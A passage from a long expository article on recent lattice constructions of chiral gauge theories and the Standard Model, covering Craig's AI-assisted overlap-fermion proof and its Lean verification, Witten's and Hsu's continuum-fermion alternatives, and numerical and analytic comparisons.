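Next, the proof has to compare fermion states on two lattices of different sizes. Each coarse site corresponds to $3^4=81$ fine sites, so the fine lattice has 81 times as many states. Craig's preprint places each coarse state inside the fine space by copying its spinor to the nearby fine sites. On the remaining fine states, it extends the coarse Hermitian Wilson operator by the constant matrix $\gamma_5$. The projector on these added states is then $P_+$, the same one that the antifermions use, and their contributions to the phase cancel.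 A straight line joins the two operators:

$$H_s=(1-s)\,H_{\text{fine}}+s\,\bigl(H_{\text{coarse}}\oplus\gamma_5\bigr),\qquad 0\le s\le1 .$$

The eigenvalues of $H_s$ stay away from zero all along the line, so the allowed states on the fine lattice change smoothly into those on the enlarged coarse lattice. The intermediate operators don't have to come from a gauge field, which avoids the obstacle that kept Lüscher's U(1) method from working for the strong and weak forces.

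The comparisons must also add up to a finite current, and showing that they do is the other result Craig attributes specifically to Astra. Each refinement multiplies the number of fine sites by 81, so each site's contribution has to shrink faster than the number of sites grows. It does because of the same anomaly cancellation that makes the return phase tend to 1 on fine lattices.

Craig does not say in more detail in the acknowledgments who contributed what. For example, the idea of interpolating the operators could have been part of his strategy or part of Astra's construction.

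### How reliable the account is

Nearly everything known about the division of labor comes from Craig. He is a visiting scientist at OpenAI, which published his post and benefits commercially from the account that its model led the proof of a result physicists had sought for fifty years. Newsroom America names OpenAI as its source, and 智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026), a longer Chinese account, retells the post, so neither independently confirms what Craig says.

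Still, there are reasons to believe the main outline. The preprint appeared almost six weeks before the post and already gave Astra the leading role in the proof. Craig named the experts who followed the project, and they could object if his account were wrong. He also credited Astra with the detailed proof, which a sole author has little personal reason to do, although Astra is a product of a company he works with.

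Astra's record makes the claim more plausible. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. But those problems have definite answers that a program can check, so an earlier release of ten mathematical results is a closer comparison to a proof of more than a hundred pages. The website Noqta reports that Astra proved all ten, including the existence of nonsofic groups, using about \$2,000 worth of computation at the prices OpenAI charged for another model. All the proofs came with Lean versions.

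That release also included walkthroughs of the model's chain of thought for each result. The supplements that Craig describes document his checks of the finished proof, but none is a transcript of the work that led to it. A transcript could show whether Astra proposed the reconstructed connection unprompted or only after Craig had ruled out several alternatives, and what went wrong in the earlier rounds. Craig's reference to several rounds suggests that earlier versions had problems, but neither Newsroom America nor 智东西 mentions a failed attempt, a correction or the time the project took. The evidence supports the claim that Astra led the detailed proof, but does not show how much steering it needed.

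The preprint also had more human involvement than some other AI-generated physics. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the manuscripts it released in late October as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would then organize groups to understand. Craig's experts were involved before publication, and he rewrote the proof himself.

None of this affects whether the theorem is true. Craig cites Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and adds three checks to the human review: a formal proof in Lean, a calculation in two dimensions, and a second derivation of the measure.

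### The proof in Lean

Lean is a computer language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Craig's formalization is based on a separate document, the *Mathematical companion*, which contains the mathematical statements of the SU(5) construction and of its restriction to the four Standard Model groups. All sixteen modules of the Lean version compiled without errors or warnings.

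Two further tests exclude the known ways to get a false theorem past the compiler. First, someone writing in Lean can type a placeholder instead of a proof, or declare a convenient statement to be an axiom. The first test therefore lists every axiom and placeholder that a theorem ultimately depends on. For Craig's theorems, it found no placeholders and only Lean's standard axioms, such as the axiom of choice. Second, code can in principle add a theorem to Lean's stored library without sending the proof through the kernel. The second test therefore replays every stored proof through the kernel, which accepted them all.

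These checks verify the formal statements under the assumptions recorded with them. They are especially valuable here because much of the argument consists of estimates in which a constant $C$ changes its value from line to line, while the bound has to hold for every lattice size and every level of refinement. Lean has to verify every estimate, whereas a human referee would normally work through some of them closely and read the rest for plausibility.

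What the kernel cannot check is whether a formal statement has the meaning that a reader expects. The definition of locality is a good example. Craig's theorem requires that changing a link at distance $d$ affect the current by at most $Ce^{-\lambda d}$, with the same constants for every lattice size $L$. Compare two ways to write this:

$$\exists\,C,\lambda\;\;\forall L:\;\dots\qquad\qquad\forall L\;\;\exists\,C,\lambda:\;\dots$$

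The version on the left is the intended condition, while the one on the right looks almost the same but puts almost no constraint on the current. On a periodic lattice with $L$ sites in each direction, no two sites are more than $2L$ steps apart. If the largest response anywhere on the lattice is $B$, choosing $C=Be^{2\lambda L}$ satisfies the bound even for a current that depends strongly on the most distant links. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

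Assumptions need the same attention. A formal theorem's conclusion holds only under its stated conditions, and the axiom check does not flag those conditions. The bound on the plaquettes is an acceptable condition because it is part of what Craig claims. Assuming that $H_s$ has no zero eigenvalue would not be acceptable, since the preprint claims to prove this.

Craig had AI agents review whether the Lean statements, including their assumptions, match the *Mathematical companion*. This review is the least reliable step in the formal verification, because Astra wrote both the proof and the formalization, and AI agents may share a misunderstanding that a person would notice. But anyone who reads Lean can repeat the review, which takes much less time than checking the proof. The supplement *Lean verification of the mathematical companion* contains the source code, the software versions, the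 records of the checks and the agents' review.

The description of the *Mathematical companion* covers only SU(5) and the Standard Model. For other SU($N$) theories, readers have the written proof, which reuses most of the same steps.

### Definitions that are mathematically sound but physically wrong

Even if the Lean code matched the preprint perfectly, that would not settle whether the physics is right. Craig writes that far more can go wrong in physics than a conclusion failing to follow from its definitions and assumptions. A small change to the overlap operator shows how serious such problems can be.

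Craig uses $H=\gamma_5(aD_W-1)$. Suppose that someone wrote a plus sign instead:

$$H_+=\gamma_5(aD_W+1).$$

Since $D_W+D_W^\dagger$ has no negative eigenvalues, this operator satisfies

$$H_+^2=1+a\,(D_W+D_W^\dagger)+a^2D_W^\dagger D_W\;\ge\;1$$

for every gauge field, admissible or not. One can then raise the added 1 gradually to a very large number without any eigenvalue reaching zero. At the end of this process the sign of the operator is simply $\gamma_5$, and the allowed fermion states no longer depend on the gauge field. Starting from one fixed basis there and transporting it back gives a smooth, local, gauge-invariant measure. The argument is much shorter than Craig's, and it works for any SU(5) fermions, even those with an anomaly.

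But the resulting theory contains no massless particles, which is why Neuberger warned against this sign. A Lean proof of this theorem would pass every test that Craig's passed, but it would be useless for the Standard Model.

One line of the preprint is enough to check that Craig's operator has the correct sign. Other choices take more judgment to check. He adopted Lüscher's conditions because physicists expect a local lattice theory with the right symmetries to have the right continuum limit, but the formal proof does not include that expectation. It also does not include reflection positivity, which Craig lists as an open question.

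For such questions, the human experts matter more than Lean, and Craig chose people who know the subject well. Golterman and Shamir have worked on lattice chiral gauge theories since the 1990s and developed a competing approach that fixes the gauge. Kronfeld coauthored a 1993 method for constructing continuum gauge fields from lattice ones. Craig credits Astra with finding the right procedure for this same task.

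Craig thanks Golterman and Shamir for their "probing questions" throughout the project, and Kronfeld for his expertise and comments on the manuscript. In the post, as Newsroom America summarizes it, he says that all three reviewed Astra's proof and that their questions helped build confidence in the result. His acknowledgments do not specify which questions they asked or whether they checked every estimate. They were also helping an author improve his paper, whereas the physicists' committee for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was vetting the result. Their involvement is good evidence that the construction has no obvious physical mistake, but Craig's thanks do not show that they endorse every claim in the preprint.

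### A calculation in two dimensions

*A two-dimensional chiral SU(5) measure*, a supplement, tests the formulas numerically by carrying out an analogous construction on a two-dimensional lattice. The admissible domain is explicit there, whereas the four-dimensional theorem guarantees only that some sufficiently small threshold exists. Craig leaves its best numerical value for later work.

For specified examples, the supplement computes the measure current directly and compares it with the fermions' response to a gauge transformation, which the current's divergence must cancel at every site. It also compares the current with the phase of the full fermion determinant. A small gauge transformation tests only the immediate response to a change of axes, while the determinant also tests whether many small changes add up correctly. A wrong sign in the current or a missing factor of two would show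 up in such a comparison, even if every inequality in the proof allowed for a generous constant.

In four dimensions, a direct calculation of this kind would be impractical. Consider the ten-component SU(5) multiplet on a lattice with eight sites in each direction, and refine it once by a factor of three:

| | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sites on the finer lattice | 576 | 331,776 |
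| Spin components | 2 | 4 |
| Rows of the Wilson operator | 11,520 | about 13 million |
| Memory for the full matrix | about 2 gigabytes | about 3 million gigabytes |

An ordinary computer can diagonalize the smaller matrix and compute its determinant, but the larger matrix has too many entries to store. Programs for lattice QCD avoid storing such matrices because they mostly need only the operator's action on a few vectors at a time, but the phase of a determinant depends on all the eigenvalues.

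The two-dimensional model has a different anomaly, which limits how much it can confirm. In four dimensions the anomaly involves three generators of the gauge group, and the contributions of the $\mathbf{10}$ and the $\bar{\mathbf 5}$ have opposite signs. In two dimensions it involves only two generators:

$$\sum_{\text{left}}\mathrm{tr}\,(t_at_b)-\sum_{\text{right}}\mathrm{tr}\,(t_at_b)=0 .$$

For $a=b$, every left-handed multiplet that carries charge contributes with the same sign, so the contributions of left-handed fermions alone can never cancel. Conjugating a multiplet does not help because the product of two generators does not change sign. A consistent chiral theory in two dimensions therefore also needs right-handed fermions. For example, one left-handed $\mathbf{10}$ and three right-handed $\mathbf 5$'s would satisfy the condition.

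A two-dimensional calculation can test the comparison of lattices, the formula for the current and the reconstruction of the phase, but not the cubic cancellation that makes the four-dimensional current converge. Readers have to rely on the proof for that cancellation.

### A second way to build the measure

Craig considers agreement between different methods perhaps the most convincing check in theoretical physics. His main proof starts from the measure current and ends with the measure. The second derivation works in the opposite order, building the measure directly from a simple reference state. It requires some auxiliary local choices and averages over the phase corrections they produce.

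The spin in a magnetic field illustrates a direct choice. One can use "spin up" as the reference state and choose the phase of the allowed state so that its overlap with spin up is positive. This gives the state $v$ used earlier, which fails at the south pole because the overlap there is zero and doesn't determine a phase. Another reference state would fail somewhere else, and for a single spin, no combination of such choices can be smooth everywhere. Anomaly-free fermions don't have this obstruction, and corrections can make the local choices fit together.

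The order of construction affects where an error could occur. In the main proof, the current is local from the start, and the hard part is proving global consistency. If the argument with paired eigenvalues were wrong, a loop of gauge fields could end with the wrong phase. A measure built directly assigns one phase to each gauge field, so returning to the same field automatically gives the same phase. The proof must then show that the phase is smooth, local and gauge-invariant.

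Craig reports that the two measures agree up to exponentially local counterterms. To see what this means, let $\mathfrak L^{(1)}$ and $\mathfrak L^{(2)}$ be their measure terms. Both reproduce the same return phase around every loop, so

$$\exp\Bigl(i\oint_\gamma(\mathfrak L^{(1)}-\mathfrak L^{(2)})\Bigr)=1 .$$

Within one connected piece of the space of admissible fields, the integral of the difference along a path therefore gives a phase that depends only on the endpoint. Up to a constant, the ratio of the measures is a function of the gauge field,

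$$\frac{\text{measure 1}}{\text{measure 2}}=e^{-iG(U)},$$

and it is gauge-invariant because both measures are. Using measure 1 is the same as using measure 2 and changing the gauge action from $S$ to $S+iG$.

Any two gauge-invariant measures differ by some gauge-invariant phase, so locality is the important part of the result. If $G$ depended strongly on links far apart, the two measures could describe different physics. A local $G$ is a sum of terms that each depend almost entirely on a small neighborhood, like the terms of the action. If both measures also respect reflections of the lattice, the lowest-order term that $G$ can contain for smooth fields is the density of the instanton number, whose total does not change when the field varies slightly. All other terms carry positive powers of the lattice spacing. Physicists expect the difference between the measures to disappear in the continuum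 limit, apart from a possible shift of the theta angles.

The two derivations share the overlap operator and the admissibility condition, so their agreement would not reveal a mistake in how either is defined. Craig fairly describes the second method as independent. But he writes in his acknowledgments that Astra carried out the tests he and his colleagues proposed, so the same model may well have produced both derivations. Witten's construction, which keeps the fermions in the continuum, comes closer to independent confirmation from outside the project.

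## The alternative that keeps fermions in the continuum

Fermions in continuous spacetime have no doublers, and if their anomalies cancel, their path integral in any smooth gauge field is well defined. One can therefore put only the gauge field on a lattice, fill it in between the edges to get a smooth connection, and let continuum fermions move in it. Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a construction of this kind in October 2026. Witten independently developed a more general one and published it on 3 November.

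For gauge fields without instantons, Witten's path integral is

$$Z=\int_{\text{admissible}}\prod_{\langle xy\rangle}dU_{xy}\;e^{-I(U)}\;|\det D_W^+|\;\exp\bigl(-i\pi\,\eta(D_Y)\bigr).$$

The product runs over all links, and $I$ is a lattice action such as Wilson's. The last two factors are the fermion weight. $D_W^+$ is the Dirac operator of the chiral fermions on the four-dimensional spacetime $W$, and $D_Y$ is a Dirac operator on a five-dimensional space $Y$ whose boundary is $W$. Both operators contain the interpolated gauge field.

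The integral has finitely many variables, as in ordinary lattice gauge theory. Doubling does not arise because the fermions are not on the lattice, but each fermion weight depends on operators with infinitely many modes. Craig's construction uses finite matrices at every step, but needs an infinite sequence of finer lattices to fix the measure.

### From links to a smooth field

Hsu uses Craig's reconstructed connection. Witten gives a different interpolation, which works for any compact gauge group. It fills in the edges first, then the squares, then the cubes, and finally the four-dimensional hypercubes.

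A hypercube has 16 corners and 32 edges. One can set 15 of the link variables to the identity by changing the color axes at the corners. Each of the other 17 then equals the transport around the boundary of a surface made of at most three plaquettes. If the field is admissible, these link variables lie within $3\varepsilon$ of the identity, so their logarithms are unambiguous. The potential on each edge is the logarithm of its link variable divided by the lattice spacing. One then solves the Yang–Mills equations inside each square, with the potential on the edges as boundary values and a condition that fixes the gauge. The solution exists and is unique for weak fields. The same step extends the field to the cubes and then to the interior of the hypercube.

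Neighboring hypercubes generally use different axes at their shared corners. Because every solution is unique, the two potentials on a shared face differ by exactly one gauge transformation, and the pieces fit together. The resulting field strength is at most of order $\varepsilon/a^2$ everywhere, and the field can carry instanton number.

This interpolation is continuous, but its field strength jumps between hypercubes. The fermion weight still makes sense, although a smooth field would be easier to handle numerically. Witten describes two ways to smooth it, and credits the second to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5:

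| Interpolation | Transport along the edges | Smooth? | Links that affect the field at a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig's averages over paths | Close to the link variables | Yes | Those within a fixed distance |
| Witten's, cell by cell | Equal to the link variables | No | Those of the same hypercube |
| The same, followed by a short diffusion of the gauge field | Close to the link variables | Yes | Mostly nearby ones, with a rapidly decreasing tail |
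| The same, with each cell's field squeezed away from its faces | Equal to the link variables | Yes | Those of the same hypercube |

### What earlier versions lacked

The idea of keeping fermions in the continuum dates back at least to 1982, when Flume and Wyler tried it in a two-dimensional model. In the mid-1990s, Gerard 't Hooft argued for regulating the gauge field first and leaving the fermions in the continuum. Hsu, Kronfeld, and Hernández and Sundrum developed their own versions at about the same time.

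These proposals already contained much of the strategy, but they did not fully define the fermion phase. Kronfeld kept a finite number of fermion modes and added explicit counterterms to restore gauge invariance. In 1995 Hsu compared the eigenfunctions of the Dirac operator in a given gauge field with those in a reference field, and took the phase from their overlaps. This gives a definite phase for $N$ left-handed and $N$ right-handed eigenfunctions, but he did not prove that it converges as $N$ grows. He also expected it to agree with the five-dimensional phase in Witten's formula, but did not prove this. Hsu says in the new paper that this comparison is still open. His 2026 construction does not depend on it.

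Two later developments filled the gap. Craig's reconstruction provides a smooth field for the Standard Model's gauge group, including fields with nontrivial topology. For the phase, Xianzhe Dai and Daniel Freed proved a theorem in 1994 about how eta-invariants combine when two spaces are glued. Witten and Kazuya Yonekura gave the fullest physical justification of the resulting formula in 2019. Witten suggests that his note's main novelty may be its more precise treatment of the fermion path integral and its anomalies.

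### The size and the phase of the determinant

The absolute value is the easier factor. The operator $D_W^{+\dagger}D_W^+$ has no negative eigenvalues and resembles the Laplace operator, so any standard method gives it a finite determinant. $|\det D_W^+|$ is the square root of that determinant.

The phase needs the fifth dimension. A circle is the boundary of a disk, so one can fill in a four-dimensional torus by replacing one of its four circles with a disk. This gives a possible $Y$, and the gauge field extends smoothly over it if it has no topological obstruction. With $\gamma_5$ as the fifth gamma matrix, one gets a five-dimensional Dirac operator. Michael Atiyah, Vijay Patodi and Isadore Singer found a boundary condition that makes its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ real. The eta-invariant is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones, with a smooth cutoff because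 both numbers are infinite:

$$\eta=\lim_{\delta\to0}\sum_k e^{-\delta|\lambda_k|}\,\operatorname{sign}\lambda_k .$$

Here a zero eigenvalue counts as positive.

A simple example shows that $\eta$ need not be a whole number. A charged particle on a circle can have the eigenvalues $n+\alpha$, where $n$ runs over all whole numbers and $0<\alpha<1$ depends on the gauge field. Summing the two geometric series gives

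$$\eta=\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{e^{-\delta\alpha}-e^{-\delta(1-\alpha)}}{1-e^{-\delta}}=1-2\alpha .$$

For example, if $\alpha=\tfrac14$, then $\eta=\tfrac12$ and $e^{-i\pi\eta}=-i$. When $\alpha$ rises through a whole number, one eigenvalue changes from negative to positive and $\eta$ jumps from $-1$ to $+1$. The exponential stays continuous because $e^{i\pi}=e^{-i\pi}$.

The formula for the phase comes from a heavy fermion that lives in $Y$. With the right sign of its mass $m$, it has a massless chiral mode confined to the boundary, much like the five-dimensional fermion behind the overlap operator. The five-dimensional theory has no anomaly. To make its path integral finite, Witten adds a regulator field of mass $M$ that contributes inversely, so each eigenvalue gives the factor

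$$\frac{-i\lambda_k+m}{-i\lambda_k+M}.$$

At $m=M$ the factor is 1. Now lower $m$ to $-M$, where the boundary has its chiral mode. The factor again has absolute value 1, but for an eigenvalue much smaller than $M$ its phase has turned by $-\pi$ if $\lambda_k$ is positive and by $+\pi$ if it is negative. With a suitable cutoff on the large eigenvalues, these turns add up to $-\pi\eta$. The modes on the boundary contribute $|\det D_W^+|$, so the whole path integral is

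$$|\det D_W^+|\,e^{-i\pi\eta(D_Y)} .$$

This product varies smoothly with the gauge field even though its factors do not. Where the determinant passes through zero, its absolute value has a kink like the one in $|x|$ at $x=0$. The factor $e^{-i\pi\eta}$ changes sign at the same place, so the product has no kink, just as $|x|\operatorname{sign}x=x$.

### Why the choice of filling does not matter

Many five-dimensional spaces have the same boundary, and the gauge field extends over each of them in many ways. The formula defines a four-dimensional theory only if all these choices give the same phase.

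Take two fillings $Y$ and $Y'$ of the same spacetime. Reverse the orientation of $Y'$ and glue the two together along their common boundary to form a closed space $\bar Y$. By the theorem of Dai and Freed,

$$\frac{e^{-i\pi\eta(Y)}}{e^{-i\pi\eta(Y')}}=e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)} .$$

If the right-hand side is 1 for every closed five-dimensional space with any gauge field, the phase does not depend on the filling. The converse also holds, because if the value for some closed space is not 1, cutting that space along a small four-dimensional sphere gives two fillings of the sphere with different phases. Witten therefore takes the condition $e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)}=1$ as the precise meaning of "anomaly-free", for both local and global anomalies.

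The circle example is a one-dimensional version of this condition. A fermion of charge $q$ has eigenvalues $n+q\alpha$ and contributes the phase $-e^{2\pi iq\alpha}$. For several fermions, the product of these phases does not depend on the gauge field if the charges sum to zero, which is like the cancellation of a local anomaly. If the number of fermions is odd, a factor of $-1$ remains that is constant under small changes of the field, much like a global anomaly.

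In five dimensions, a small change of the gauge field changes $\eta$ by an amount proportional to the familiar anomaly sums. When these vanish, $e^{-i\pi\eta(\bar Y)}$ does not change under any smooth deformation. An index theorem goes further. If $\bar Y$ is itself the boundary of a six-dimensional space $Z$ over which the gauge field extends, then

$$\text{index}(D_Z)=\int_Z\Phi-\tfrac12\,\eta(\bar Y),$$

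where $\Phi$ is built from the same anomaly sums. For $\Phi=0$ the theorem makes $\eta$ an even integer, because the index is a whole number, and so the phase is 1. Only five-dimensional spaces that are not such boundaries can have a global anomaly.

For SU(5) there are no such spaces, as Hsu notes. The Standard Model's fermions are SU(5) fermions restricted to a subgroup, so they inherit a phase that does not depend on the filling. For SU(2) there is essentially one case to check, for example an instanton on a four-dimensional sphere, extended unchanged around a circle. The nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs $\lambda,-\lambda$ and cancel in $\eta$, so $\eta$ equals the number of zero modes. A single left-handed doublet has one zero mode, so $e^{-i\pi\eta}=-1$ and the theory is inconsistent.

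### Fields with instantons

The formula fails for a field on $W$ with nonzero instanton number. Such a field cannot extend over any filling, because its instanton number would then be zero. The Dirac operator also has zero modes, by an index theorem, so its determinant vanishes.

Where the filling is missing, Witten uses a $Y$ with additional boundaries and places reference fields on them to balance the instanton number. The phases of these reference fields are the theta angles discussed earlier.

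To handle the zero modes, he replaces the determinant with a path integral that contains additional fermion fields, one for each zero mode. Let $\psi_i$ be the zero modes of one handedness on all the boundaries together and $\psi'_i$ those of the other. For fermion fields at the points $x_j$ and antifermion fields at $y_j$, the result up to a sign is

$$|\det{}'D_W^+|\;e^{-i\pi\eta(D_Y)}\;\det[\psi_i(x_j)]\;\det[\bar\psi'_i(y_j)],$$

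where the prime on the determinant means that it leaves out the zero modes. The boundary condition in five dimensions must now say which zero mode continues into which, and this takes a unitary matrix that one can choose freely. A different choice changes $e^{-i\pi\eta}$ and the last determinant by opposite phases, so the product stays the same.

With three generations, Hsu finds that a weak gauge field of instanton number one requires twelve additional fermion fields, nine for quarks and three for leptons. Baryon number and lepton number then each change by three, while their difference stays the same. Physicists have known this rule for the electroweak theory since the 1970s. Here it follows from the usual continuum argument, even though the gauge field is on a lattice.

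### How general the method is

In four dimensions, Witten's construction covers every compact gauge group and every anomaly-free set of fermions, because it uses no special property of either. It also extends to other dimensions, for example to chiral fermions in two dimensions and fermions with time-reversal symmetry in three.

Spacetime can also be any compact space on which fermions can exist, not just a torus. Lattice work normally uses a torus, but gravity exists, so a consistent Standard Model should also make sense on curved spacetimes. He divides the space into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and refines them in a way that keeps them from becoming ever flatter.

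Witten presents his method as a variant of Craig's and credits Craig with "several new ideas". He expects that modest extensions of Craig's and Hsu's arguments would cover his more general cases. His own method doesn't need the estimates in Craig's proof, and he does not repeat or check them.

### The Higgs field and Yukawa couplings

Hsu's main addition is the part of the Standard Model that gives fermions their masses. He represents the Higgs field with a pair of complex numbers on each site. To get a smooth field, he uses Craig's reconstruction to carry the values at nearby sites to each point of spacetime, then averages them with smooth weights.

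The Yukawa couplings create a new problem because they make some fermion loops infinite. A loop with $n$ Yukawa vertices contains $n$ propagators, each of which falls off as $1/p$ at large momentum $p$, so its size is roughly

$$\int\frac{d^4p}{p^n}\sim\int dp\,p^{3-n}.$$

This diverges for $n\le4$. Terms with odd $n$ vanish because the gauge transformation $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,1,-1,-1)$, applied at every site, leaves all the links unchanged but reverses the sign of the Higgs field. The divergent terms have the form of the Higgs mass and kinetic terms for $n=2$, and of the Higgs self-interaction for $n=4$. The Standard Model already contains all three terms, so their coefficients can absorb the infinities.

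To carry this out without breaking gauge symmetry, Hsu leaves the massless Dirac operator $D$ alone and suppresses high momenta only at the Yukawa vertices. If $V$ is the Yukawa term, he replaces it with

$$V_\Lambda=f\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+DD^\dagger}{\Lambda^2}\right)V\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+D^\dagger D}{\Lambda^2}\right).$$

The function $f$ equals 1 for small arguments and 0 for large ones, $\Lambda$ is the cutoff, and $\sigma$ is an auxiliary mass. Only finitely many modes pass such a filter. Wherever $D$ has an inverse, the fermion weight is

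$$W_\Lambda=W_0\,\det\bigl(1+D^{-1}V_\Lambda\bigr),$$

with $W_0$ the massless weight, and the determinant is that of a finite matrix. The filters transform like the Dirac operator, so gauge symmetry is exact at every $\Lambda$. The treatment of anomalies and of the zero modes required by the index theorem remains as it was without masses.

He then subtracts the divergent terms and sends $\Lambda$ to infinity while keeping the lattice spacing fixed. For a single fermion with a slowly varying mass, the two-vertex loop adds two parts to the Higgs mass term. One grows as $\Lambda^2$, with a coefficient that depends on the shape of $f$, and the other is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Both parts depend on arbitrary choices, so they can't be physical. The subtraction removes the first part, and a finite adjustment removes the second. The final weight depends on neither $f$ nor $\sigma$.

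Hsu's theorem says that the remaining integral over the gauge and Higgs fields is finite and exactly gauge-invariant for Yukawa couplings of any finite size. It holds under these conditions:

- The lattice has a fixed spacing and a finite volume.
- The plaquettes satisfy the admissibility condition needed to reconstruct the gauge field, which is weaker than the one Craig needs for overlap fermions.
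- The Higgs field stays below a fixed maximum at every site.
- The gauge group is the version with $q=6$.
- The fermions are those of the minimal Standard Model, without right-handed neutrinos or Majorana masses.

Finiteness is a modest property here, since the integral runs over a bounded region. Most of the work goes into showing that the weight is continuous and gauge-invariant after the cutoff is removed. Defining averages requires a nonzero total integral, which Hsu has not proved even without Yukawa couplings. His positivity theorem does not cover Yukawa couplings either, and he does not prove a counterpart of Craig's locality bounds. The weight as a whole cannot be local, because a massless fermion has real long-range effects, but whether its lattice artifacts are local remains an open question.

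AI models also contributed to both papers. Hsu describes the technical details of his appendices as "entirely AI-led", mostly by GPT Astra, with checks by Claude and other models, and he takes responsibility for the results. Those appendices contain the proof that the Yukawa cutoff can be removed. Astra also worked on Craig's paper, so Hsu's is less independent of it than it might seem. Witten thanks Claude Opus 5.5 for help with many details, but the main facts about the fermion path integral that he relies on were published years before these models existed.

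### Whether the two fermion weights agree

Craig's weight and the continuum weight are different functions of the same links. If both describe the Standard Model, they should agree for smooth fields as the lattice becomes finer, up to local terms that the couplings can absorb. Comparing return phases around closed loops can't establish that they agree, because two weights with the same return phases can still differ by a gauge-invariant phase factor.

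Hsu made a first comparison for weak, smooth fields, for which an expansion around zero field converges. To include the reconstructed connection, he had to assume it approximates the original field closely enough. *Matching lattice and continuum chiral determinants at finite volume* (Liu, 2026) removed both restrictions. Liu considers one SU(5) generation on a flat torus of side $L$, without instantons or Yukawa couplings. He starts from a smooth gauge field, computes its exact link variables at spacing $a$, and compares how the two weights respond to a small change $b$ of the field.

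For the phases, Liu proves that

$$\left|\operatorname{Im}\,\delta_b\log\frac{W_{\text{overlap}}}{W_{\text{continuum}}}\right|\le C\left(\frac aL\right)^{\alpha}\lVert b\rVert_\alpha,\qquad 0<\alpha\le1 .$$

The norm $\lVert b\rVert_\alpha$ adds up the Fourier amplitudes of $b$, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to short wavelengths. For $\alpha=1$, halving the lattice spacing halves the bound. The bound requires a similar limit on the background field. The background can be strong, but the Dirac operator must stay a fixed distance from having a zero mode.

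The phases converge without any subtraction because of the particular fermions in the theory. For an SU(5) matrix $g$, the traces in the fermion representation $R=\mathbf{10}\oplus\bar{\mathbf5}$ and in its conjugate satisfy

$$\operatorname{tr}_Rg-\operatorname{tr}_{\bar R}g=\det(1-g).$$

Near the identity all five eigenvalues of $1-g$ are small, so the right-hand side starts at fifth order. The representation and its conjugate therefore give the same result in any loop with up to four external gauge fields, so the loop's contribution is real. The first loop that can affect the phase has five propagators, and its momentum integral converges. Craig's measure current converges for the same reason.

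The absolute values do need a subtraction. Liu shows that a single local counterterm is enough. It is a multiple of the Yang–Mills action, so it shifts the gauge coupling, and he calculates its coefficient, including the finite part. With this subtraction, the responses of the complete complex weights agree to order $a/L$ for sufficiently smooth fields. Integrating the responses along a path of such fields shows that the ratio of the weights at its two ends also agrees. In an expansion in powers of the gauge field at fixed external momenta, each term converges faster, with an error of order $(a/L)^2$ times a logarithm.

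Liu also checked the rates numerically in a hypercharge field so strong that the expansion around zero field diverges. He evaluated the continuum weight at the original smooth field instead of the reconstructed one. The phase difference decreased roughly as $a^2$, and the difference in absolute value decreased as $a^2$ with a logarithmic correction whose size he had calculated in advance.

This is good evidence that the two constructions describe the same physics in smooth fields, but it is a weaker test of the measure, which was the hardest part for Craig. Hsu estimates that the measure current contributes only about $a^6$ to the response in a smooth field, so the agreement depends almost entirely on the overlap operator. The current matters most in fields that are rough at the scale of the grid, which Liu's theorem does not cover. Liu also takes Craig's formulas and bounds for the measure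 as given.

### A numerical test in two dimensions

Witten's formula is easiest to test where the exact answer is known. Misumi (2026), in *Numerical tests of chiral fermion weights with η-invariant phases*, used the two-dimensional 3450 model. This is a U(1) theory whose name lists its charges: 3 and 4 for the left-handed fermions, 5 and 0 for the right-handed ones. In two dimensions the anomaly depends on the squares of the charges, and it cancels because

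$$3^2+4^2=5^2+0^2 .$$

Most of the calculations without magnetic flux used a lattice of $3\times3$ sites, with a smooth interpolation that reproduces every link variable. Misumi computed the absolute value of the fermion weight from the two-dimensional Dirac operator. For the phase, he filled in the two-dimensional torus to make a solid torus and computed $\eta$ from the spectrum of a three-dimensional operator. He used the exact formulas only for comparison.

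The first test averaged Polyakov loops, the phases that a charge acquires going around the torus, over a $16\times16$ grid of gauge fields with no field strength. In the second test, the fermions' response to the gauge field gave the field a mass $m$, which in the exact solution is $5/\sqrt\pi$ times the coupling $e$.

For one unit of magnetic flux, the fermions have $3+4+5=12$ zero modes, so the determinant vanishes. Misumi therefore calculated a path integral with twelve fermion fields, following Witten's prescription. The extra dimension was a cylinder with the field of interest at one end and a uniform reference field at the other.

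| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Average Polyakov loops | Within 0.04% of the exact values |
| The same without the eta-invariant | About 3% of the exact values |
| Induced mass, $m/e$ | 2.82089 (exact: 2.82095) |
| Size of the twelve-fermion path integral | Within 0.8% of the exact result |
| Error in its phase, with the eta-invariant | 0.2–0.5 milliradians |
| Error in its phase, without the eta-invariant | 1.8–3.0 milliradians |

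He also extended the same boundary field into the third dimension in different ways. The phase of each charged fermion changed by 15 to 46 milliradians. In the anomaly-free combination these changes canceled to less than 0.2 milliradians, as they should if the choice of extension has no effect.

The Polyakov loops are the clearest evidence that the phase is essential, since omitting it removes about 97 per cent of the answer. Because the model is abelian, the calculation tests the formula for the fermion weight but not the interpolation of nonabelian fields, which the strong and weak forces require.

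## Whether the lattice theory has a Hilbert space

A Euclidean path integral gives averages over fields in a spacetime where time is just another direction. A quantum theory also needs a Hilbert space of states, probabilities that are never negative, and a Hamiltonian, the operator whose eigenvalues are the possible energies. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader worked out when all of these can be constructed from the Euclidean averages. On a lattice, the main condition is reflection positivity.

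### From averages to states

Number the time steps by $t$ and reflect the lattice about the plane halfway between $t=0$ and $t=1$, so that $t$ becomes $1-t$. Let $F$ be any polynomial in the fields at times $t\ge1$. Its mirror image $\Theta(F)$ contains the fields at the reflected times, with fermion and antifermion fields exchanged, their order reversed and all coefficients complex-conjugated. The theory is reflection positive if

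$$\langle\Theta(F)\,F\rangle\ge0$$

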